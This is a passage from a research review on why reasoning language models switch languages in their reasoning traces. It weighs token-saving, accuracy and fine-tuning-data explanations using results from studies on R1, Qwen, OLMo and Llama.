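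The Qwen results call for more caution. When QwQ-32B was instructed to reason in Korean, only 5.9% of its traces were in Korean, yet its reported token saving for Korean is 90.1%. The average token count could be this low if traces in the wrong language were counted as zero tokens. Qwen3's savings of 27.7% in Chinese and 35.8% in Russian, with little loss of accuracy, are more trustworthy because nearly all of those traces were in the requested language. The same was true of R1's traces, except in Arabic, where about 10% were in another language.

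Shorter traces could reflect a more compact language, so Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate them into English. They report that the translations were still much shorter than the traces R1 wrote in English. But the table they cite gives only the lengths before translation, so the size of the remaining saving is unclear. GPT-4o may also have tidied the text as it translated.

One of their examples suggests that the saving comes from less checking. When Qwen3 simplified $\sqrt{242}$ in English, it found the answer, squared it as a check, factored the number again in a different order and confirmed the result. In Chinese, it stopped once it had found the answer. Extra checking is wasteful on a problem this easy, but it may be useful on harder ones, which could help explain why R1's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 20 points lower in Korean than in English.

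### Chinese prompts for coding

Ren and colleagues tested a popular claim that writing coding prompts in Chinese cuts costs by up to 40%. They gave three models up to 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, described in English or Chinese. They report that MiniMax-2.7 used 1.28 times as many tokens per task in Chinese as in English, GPT-5.4-mini used 1.09 times as many, and GLM-5 used 0.98 times as many.

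GPT-5.4-mini fixed 18 of 50 bugs with English prompts and 12 of 46 with Chinese prompts. It used 84,347 prompt tokens per English task and 91,681 per Chinese task. That works out to about 234,000 tokens per fixed bug in English and 351,000 in Chinese, or 1.5 times as many.

These ratios contain almost no information about language. Multiplying the tokens per task by the number of tasks gives the same total for both languages, about 4.22 million for GPT-5.4-mini, and the two totals also match for each of the other two models. The 1.09 is therefore just 50 tasks divided by 46, and the 1.5 is 18 fixed bugs divided by 12. The usage logs may not have separated the two languages, in which case the team could have divided one total by two task counts. The difference in fixed bugs is real data, but it is only about one standard error.

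Even if the token totals were correct, we could learn little about reasoning traces from them. Around 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's tokens were prompt tokens, which include the code and earlier steps that the software sends back to the model, and the model produced no separate reasoning tokens. The study didn't record which language the other two models reasoned in.

### Why the savings do not match the drift

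If models switched languages to shorten their traces, R1's results suggest that Korean and Spanish would be common destinations. They aren't, and the comparison between Spanish and Chinese is especially useful because the two languages are about equally common online. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, put Spanish at 4.66% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and Chinese at 4.99%. Spanish saved R1 more tokens, but Chinese is the usual destination after English. (A similar share of web pages doesn't imply a similar share of R1's corpus, which was mostly English and Chinese.)

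On prompts in other languages, models may never learn during reinforcement learning that Korean saves tokens, because they rarely reason in Korean unless someone asks them to. Korean is only 0.84% of Common Crawl. This could explain why models that switch languages to save tokens don't switch to Korean, but it doesn't explain why they leave Korean on Korean prompts, which many models do start to answer in Korean. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, a small Qwen model began with almost entirely Korean traces and still moved to English when they trained it on harder problems. Unlike R1, this model may have saved no tokens by reasoning in Korean.

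Comparing Chinese with English provides a similar test. Li and colleagues found that nine of their ten models wrote fewer tokens on the Chinese MATH500 problems than on the English ones, with long answers cut off at 4,096 tokens. All ten switched more often on the Chinese problems. For QwQ-32B-Preview, Li and colleagues also report average lengths without this cutoff, which can be used to calculate the number of tokens per correct answer.

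| Problems | Tokens per answer, Chinese prompt | Tokens per answer, English prompt | Tokens per correct answer, Chinese prompt | Tokens per correct answer, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2,093 | 2,224 | 2,310 | 2,400 |
| Gaokao | 1,517 | 2,474 | 1,730 | 2,930 |
| AIME 2024 | 11,095 | 6,742 | 30,200 | 12,600 |

On the Gaokao questions, the model used fewer tokens and was more accurate when prompted in Chinese, but it still switched into English. The AIME results are consistent with switching to save tokens, since the model used less than half as many tokens per correct answer when prompted in English. They are also consistent with switching to improve accuracy, because the model solved more of these problems in English. With only 30 problems, a few answers that ran to the maximum length could account for much of the difference in tokens.

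R1-Zero's training also counts against the account, because its reward ignored length and its traces grew longer as training went on. The usual form of GRPO does divide each trace's update by its length, so each token in a short trace gets a larger push than each token in a long one, upward if the trace is correct and downward if it is wrong. If traces in two languages are equally accurate, and right and wrong traces are about equally long within each language, these effects cancel on average.

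The best evidence that models switch languages to save tokens comes from comparing tokenizers. Chinese takes 1.89 times as many tokens as English with OLMo 2's tokenizer and 1.30 times as many with Llama 3's. After the same reinforcement learning on Chinese problems, OLMo had almost stopped using Chinese, whereas Llama's traces were still 94.1% Chinese. OLMo also had a much larger accuracy gap between the two languages, so this comparison can't separate the effect of token count from that of accuracy.

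Telugu also seems to fit the token-saving explanation, because several tokenizers split it into many tokens and Telugu prompts consistently lead to English traces. But Swahili prompts also consistently lead to English traces, even though Swahili uses the Latin script, which tokenizers generally encode in fewer tokens.

### Single words

Token count could affect the choice of individual words even if it doesn't determine the language of the whole trace. For example, "undefined" is one token shorter than its Chinese equivalents. But Li and colleagues point out that it is also less ambiguous, because 无意义 can mean "meaningless" in the everyday sense and 未定义 can mean "not yet defined". The model might use "undefined" because it is more precise, or because it appeared more often in the mathematics the model was trained on.

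The total saving from such words is small. QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese MATH500 traces averaged 2,093 tokens, of which about 90 were in English. Even if every English token replaced two Chinese ones, the switches would shorten the average trace by only about 4%. Without a reward for brevity, training does not directly encourage even that saving.

### Length penalties and output limits

A length penalty changes the comparison between languages. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and each token costs $\lambda$ points. Switching from English to a language with shorter traces then raises the expected reward if

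$$\lambda\,(T_{\text{en}} - T_L) > a_{\text{en}} - a_L,$$

where $T$ is the average trace length. On AIME 2025, Korean saved R1 about 3,800 tokens and lowered its success rate by 20 points, so the switch would pay at a penalty above roughly 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens. On MATH500, it would pay above about 0.02 points. These are fairly small penalties, so the token-cost account could become important under a different reward, provided that the model sometimes reasons in Korean without an instruction.

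A limit on output length can have the same effect, because an unfinished trace usually has no answer. Li and Zhou studied this in *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?* (2026) using Classical Chinese, a written form much terser than modern Chinese. They had a larger model rewrite 10,000 reasoning traces in Classical Chinese, which cut the average length from 1,458 characters to 421, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the result. As a control, they fine-tuned the same Qwen3 model on concise rewrites in modern Chinese. The table shows accuracy on 588 Chinese exam questions at different output limits.

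| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 6,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4% | 32.3% | 50.9% | 58.8% |
| Concise modern Chinese | 52.2% | 52.9% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Classical Chinese | 52.9% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 55.6% |

At the tightest token limit, the original model gave no answer 87.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning under such a limit would strongly favour compact traces. At the loosest limit, the original model was the most accurate, so brevity reduced accuracy when there were enough tokens to finish.

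The control also shows that a model can save most of these tokens without changing language. At the 4,096-token limit, the original model wrote about 2,900 tokens per question, and the Classical Chinese version wrote about 460. The concise modern version wrote even fewer. These savings are far larger than R1's 43.9% for Korean. A length penalty may therefore lead a model to drop repeated checks and filler instead of switching languages.

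In *AdaMame*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on traces in five languages, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. On school mathematics in 12 languages, average output fell by about 40%, from about 270 tokens to 156. A score for how well traces kept to the prompt's language hardly changed, from 67.7% to 67.8%. The traces became shorter without drifting further from the prompt's language overall, although the average could hide opposite changes in different languages.

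*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) comes closest to comparing training with and without a length reward. Dang and Ngo trained the same distilled Qwen model on mathematics problems in three runs. Two runs rewarded correct answers and the right format. The third gave correct answers a larger reward if they were short, and added an instruction to reply only in English. Text in other languages appeared in all three runs after about 150 to 200 steps.

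This suggests that language mixing doesn't require a length reward, but it can't show whether the reward makes mixing more or less common. Dang and Ngo describe the mixing without counting it, they changed the English-only instruction along with the reward, and they limited outputs to about 4,000 tokens in all three runs. In the first run, outputs got shorter over the first 100 steps and then longer again, and the non-English text appeared while they were getting longer. If the model were switching languages to save tokens, one would expect that text to appear while outputs were getting shorter.

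Developers who discourage long outputs often discourage language mixing as well, so studying their finished models can't separate the two effects. The French company Mistral AI trained its reasoning model Magistral with a penalty near the maximum length and a bonus of 0.1 for staying in one language. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian in preliminary runs without language constraints. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a training stage with a limit of about 12,000 tokens, in which unfinished responses tended to score poorly. That stage also scored any response containing non-English text below everything else in its batch if the prompt was in English.

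A cleaner experiment would train one model twice on the same Korean problems, with a length penalty in only one run, and record the share of Korean in the traces. If models switch languages to save tokens, and this model's Korean traces were shorter than its English ones, as R1's were, the penalty should slow the drift into English.

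## Reasoning examples added after pretraining

A model's traces often follow the language of the reasoning examples that developers add after pretraining, even though the pretraining corpus is far larger. In the clearest experiment, a team at Cohere Labs fine-tuned two copies of a multilingual base model on data that differed only in the languages of the reasoning traces. One copy learned from traces in English alone, and the other from traces in English and 44 other languages. On school mathematics problems in languages other than English, the copy trained only on English traces reasoned in the prompt's language 0.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the other.

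### How a small set of examples can set a habit

DeepSeek used 804,745 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, to distill R1 into smaller models, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The total is about 4.3 billion tokens, equal to 0.024% of the 18 trillion in Qwen2.5's pretraining corpus. If a model used each language in proportion to its share of all the training text, these examples would hardly change the mix of languages in its output.

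The language of a reasoning trace depends most on the training text that resembles the current context. Web pages rarely contain a user's question followed by a marker that opens a long reasoning trace. Suppose that a pretraining corpus has 100 such texts, half in Chinese and half in English, and a developer adds 2,000 examples with English traces. English then accounts for 2,050 of the 2,100 relevant texts, or about 98%, whatever languages the trillions of other tokens are in. Real training doesn't count texts like this, but fine-tuning examples have more influence for another reason, which is that they come later and training usually goes through them several times.

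Barzdukas and colleagues needed only about 2,000 examples to train a model to reason in both English and Chinese and to behave differently in each. They sampled the model's English traces on easy science questions and had the same model translate them into Chinese. The model had produced all the reasoning in the examples itself, and the fine-tuning mainly changed when that reasoning appeared and in which language.

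Other distillation experiments suggest that examples teach a way of reasoning more than they teach facts. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models trained only on flawed traces improved almost as much as models trained on the usual data. Models also improved substantially when trained only on problems they had already mastered. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites earlier work in which just 1,000 good traces sharply improved mathematical performance.

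*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports a chemistry experiment in which fine-tuning greatly reduced such a habit. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B backtracked at least once in every trace. Only 10.6% of the 40,000 training traces contained any backtracking, and after fine-tuning on them the model backtracked in 12.6% of its own. Like language, backtracking is a feature of how a trace is written, and either can differ between examples that solve the same problem.

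### Llama and Qwen after distillation from R1

DeepSeek's distilled models are the main evidence that later data affects language mixing. Wang and colleagues compared three of them with the models DeepSeek started from, using the knights-and-knaves logic puzzles. The table shows the language entropy of the output before and after distillation, and for R1.

| Prompt | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 14B | R1 |
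|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.08 → 0.51 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.06 |
| English | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.02 |
| French | 0.12 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.64 | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Hindi | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.05 → 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Japanese | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chinese | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.07 → 0.23 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.15 |

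Entropy rose in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the average rose for all three models. It fell most for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Chinese prompts. This fits the explanation that data added after pretraining influences the reasoning language, because the distillation set contained a lot of Chinese and could have taught the model to stay in it. Arabic and French prompts account for about three-quarters of the rise for Llama, so its average is less representative of the other languages.

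One language can still dominate the text at an entropy of 0.51. With only two languages, the less common one would make up about 11% of the text if entropy is calculated with base-2 logarithms, or 20% with natural logarithms. At an entropy of 0.08, it would make up 1% to 2%. Part of the rise in entropy may come from length, since distilled models write long traces.

R1's own score on Arabic prompts is only 0.06, so the distilled Llama model did not simply copy R1's handling of Arabic questions. The Llama model probably saw few Arabic questions during distillation. Wang and colleagues suspected that the distillation set was mostly English and Chinese, and an updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* largely confirms this. It reports that the mathematics and general questions are mostly in those two languages, but gives no proportions.

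DeepSeek had also removed reasoning traces with mixed languages from the set, so the Llama model learned from traces that were mostly in one language each. It still mixed languages more afterward. A plausible reason is that an Arabic prompt makes Arabic text likely, while nearly all the long reasoning in the examples was in English or Chinese. These two tendencies could conflict and produce mixing even if no example contained it.

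### Whether drift into Chinese requires a Chinese-heavy corpus

The distilled Llama model used some Chinese on the Arabic puzzles, although little of Llama 3's pretraining text was multilingual. A model can therefore drift into Chinese without a Chinese-heavy pretraining corpus, as long as the corpus has enough Chinese for the model to learn to write it.

Pretraining is still relevant, because R1 generated the reasoning examples and its base model was pretrained on a mostly English and Chinese corpus. So the language mix of one developer's corpus can influence another developer's model through distillation.

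Li and colleagues provide a second comparison of Llama and Qwen after distillation. On the Chinese MATH500 problems, the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model switched languages at least once on 23.6%, and the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 21.2%. This difference of 12 problems out of 500 could easily be due to chance. Qwen's corpus presumably contained much more Chinese than Llama's, so similar rates after the same distillation suggest that the later examples mattered more than the pretraining mix. However, the models also differ in size, and Li and colleagues give no rate for the Llama model before distillation.

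### The languages of open reasoning datasets

Many models learn to reason from public datasets, most of which are in English. *Building Multilingual Bridges*, the paper on the Cohere Labs experiments, lists the languages of several. OpenThoughts3, a widely used collection of reasoning examples, and the first release of Nvidia's Nemotron post-training data both have only English traces.

For the second Nemotron release, Nvidia translated the prompts and answers into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Japanese but left the traces in English. A model fine-tuned on this data learns to respond to a Japanese question with an English trace and then a Japanese answer. Researchers often observe this pattern in finished models. Before attributing it to pretraining, they should check whether the developer used examples like these.

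A few datasets contain traces in other languages. One from the company Lightblue covers about 30 languages, and the one for M-Thinker, a model trained to reason in the prompt's language, covers five. Qwen has not released the data it used after pretraining Qwen3, one of the most studied model families, so nobody outside the company can check which languages its traces are in.

### Changing the traces and keeping the base model

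The Cohere Labs team started from Tiny Aya, a base model with 3.35 billion parameters that supports more than 70 languages. The multilingual version was trained on roughly two million English reasoning examples and on translated examples in 44 other languages, with fewer than 5,000 each for most of them. The English version used the same data with every trace in English. The table shows how often each version reasoned in the prompt's language, averaged over non-English languages.

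| Test | English traces only | Multilingual traces |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.8% | 96.5% |
| Harder mathematics | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Open-ended writing | 10.5% | 95.2% |
| Following instructions | 7.9% | 96.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 28.4% | 98.3% |

This experiment tests the effect of the later data directly, because the base model and its pretraining stayed the same. The English traces made English the default reasoning language despite multilingual pretraining. Some tests also asked the models to reason in the prompt's language, so the multilingual version might do so less often without that request.

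The multilingual version reasoned in the prompt's language almost every time, even though it was less accurate on the harder mathematics (11.1%, against 18.6% for the other version). Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the examples, whether or not another language would work better. Neither version went through reinforcement learning, which could have pushed the traces back toward English on these problems.

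Models can also learn from the examples to reason in the prompt's language, even when none of the examples were in that language. In a smaller experiment, the team tested models on school mathematics in languages for which they had seen no traces. Models trained on traces in English and one other language reasoned in the prompt's language 14% of the time. The rate rose to 35% with two other languages and 60% with ten.

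Ordinary questions and answers in many languages, without reasoning traces, also had an effect. When they made up 10% of the training mix, the rate in languages without traces rose from 46% to 89%, and accuracy on the same problems rose from 49% to 67%. When they made up around 40%, the model began to skip reasoning altogether. The later-data account therefore has to cover more than copied traces, since a model can apparently learn from ordinary answers to stay in the user's language and then do the same when it reasons.

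The language of the traces depends on how the model is trained as well as on which languages are in the dataset. When the team trained a model on English traces first and other languages afterwards, the model reasoned in the prompt's language at a high rate but sometimes lapsed into unexpected languages. When the team averaged the weights of models trained separately on different languages, the merged model reasoned entirely in English.

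### Teaching a model to mix languages

Developers sometimes deliberately teach models to mix languages. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B write traces mostly in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They discarded traces in which Korean made up less than 5% or more than 20% of the characters. They wanted to keep the strength of English reasoning without losing the exact wording of the Korean question.

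The idea was tested by fine-tuning two models on English, Korean or mixed reasoning traces. The table shows their accuracy on HAE-RAE Bench, a test of Korean language and culture, and on mathematics problems translated into Korean.

| Traces in training | Gemma 4B, Korean culture | Gemma 4B, mathematics | Kanana 8B, Korean culture | Kanana 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.3% | 48.1% | 66.2% | 60.5% |
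| Korean | 40.6% | 25.6% | 67.2% | 31.8% |
| Mixed | 54.9% | 55.8% | 74.6% | 57.4% |

Korean traces led to much lower accuracy in mathematics, which fits the accuracy account, although Qwen3-32B may also write worse traces in Korean. The comparison between mixed and English traces is less certain. All the mathematics scores are multiples of 1/129, which suggests a test of 129 problems. If so, Gemma solved ten more problems with mixed traces than with English ones, and Kanana solved four fewer, but each figure comes from a single evaluation. The gains on Korean culture are more consistent.

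Son and colleagues then trained nine models from six families on 260,000 examples. We could learn very little about the pretraining of one of these models from its mixed-language traces, because the developers put the mixing into the examples. The pattern they taught also resembles the prompt quoting that Lin and Jurgens found in existing models.

### Tracing non-English output to training stages

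Researchers can search the training data of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model family, for phrases that a model produces. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran this search on OLMo-2-32B's step-by-step answers to moral dilemmas in six languages. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining, 0.8% from mid-training (a shorter stage on selected text), and 2.8% from the examples used after mid-training.

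The later stages contributed more to some of the other languages. Pretraining still supplied most of the matches for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish, but the later stages had a substantially larger share for Russian. Farid and colleagues suggest that because the pretraining corpus is English-heavy, other languages may be relatively better represented in the later stages. They also note that later data contains more explanations and structured reasoning, so it may match simply because its style resembles that of the answers.

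The Russian result might help explain why OLMo-3-7B-Think kept reasoning in Russian but not in Chinese. If the data added after that model's pretraining also contained a good deal of Russian, the amount of Russian in pretraining would matter less. But OLMo-3 is a different generation with different data, and nobody has run this search on its reasoning traces.

Matching phrases are also weak evidence that the documents shaped the answers. Only about 3% of the tokens in the English answers appeared word for word in the matching documents, and removing those documents might not have changed the answers. The study covers answers in the language of the question, so it shows where a model may have learned to write its reasoning in Russian, but not why another model would switch to a different language.

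### The claim about Chinese contractors

Ted Xiao suggested that Chinese appears in o1's output because of labelling firms in China, a specific version of the explanation that data added after pretraining causes the drift. The posts that TechSpot reproduces name no firm or dataset and give no evidence that the purchased examples contained Chinese. A firm in China could well deliver English text to an American customer.

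Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* quotes an objection, from TechCrunch's report, that o1 was just as likely to switch to Hindi, Thai or another language. If so, Chinese contractors could explain only a small part of the switching. But the report gives no counts for any language, so the objection has as little evidence as the contractor explanation.

Another reply was that few reasoning datasets originally written in Chinese seemed to exist. One Chinese-speaking reader of traces from QwQ-32B-Preview noticed 等待一下 for "wait a moment", where most people would write 等一下. The phrase looks like a literal translation, so some of the model's Chinese training traces may have been machine-translated from English. But a model trained on English traces could also produce such phrases by imitating those traces in Chinese. A shortage of public datasets is also weak evidence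 about the private data that laboratories pay for.

DeepSeek's distilled models offer a partial test of whether Chinese examples can cause this behaviour. They were trained on a lot of Chinese reasoning, yet neither the distilled Llama model nor the distilled Qwen model that Li and colleagues tested switched languages on any of the 500 English MATH500 problems. If a model switched on 1% of such problems, the chance of no switches in 500 would be about 0.7%. Training on Chinese examples therefore doesn't automatically make a model switch to Chinese on English questions, at least with greedy decoding.

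The contractor claim requires more specific examples, such as English questions paired with partly Chinese traces. DeepSeek filtered out mixed traces, so its models can't show what such examples would do. Researchers could test their effect on an open model by adding Chinese passages to a known share of English examples and then applying reinforcement learning. Testing the claim for o1 itself would require searching its fine-tuning data for Chinese text, which only OpenAI can do.
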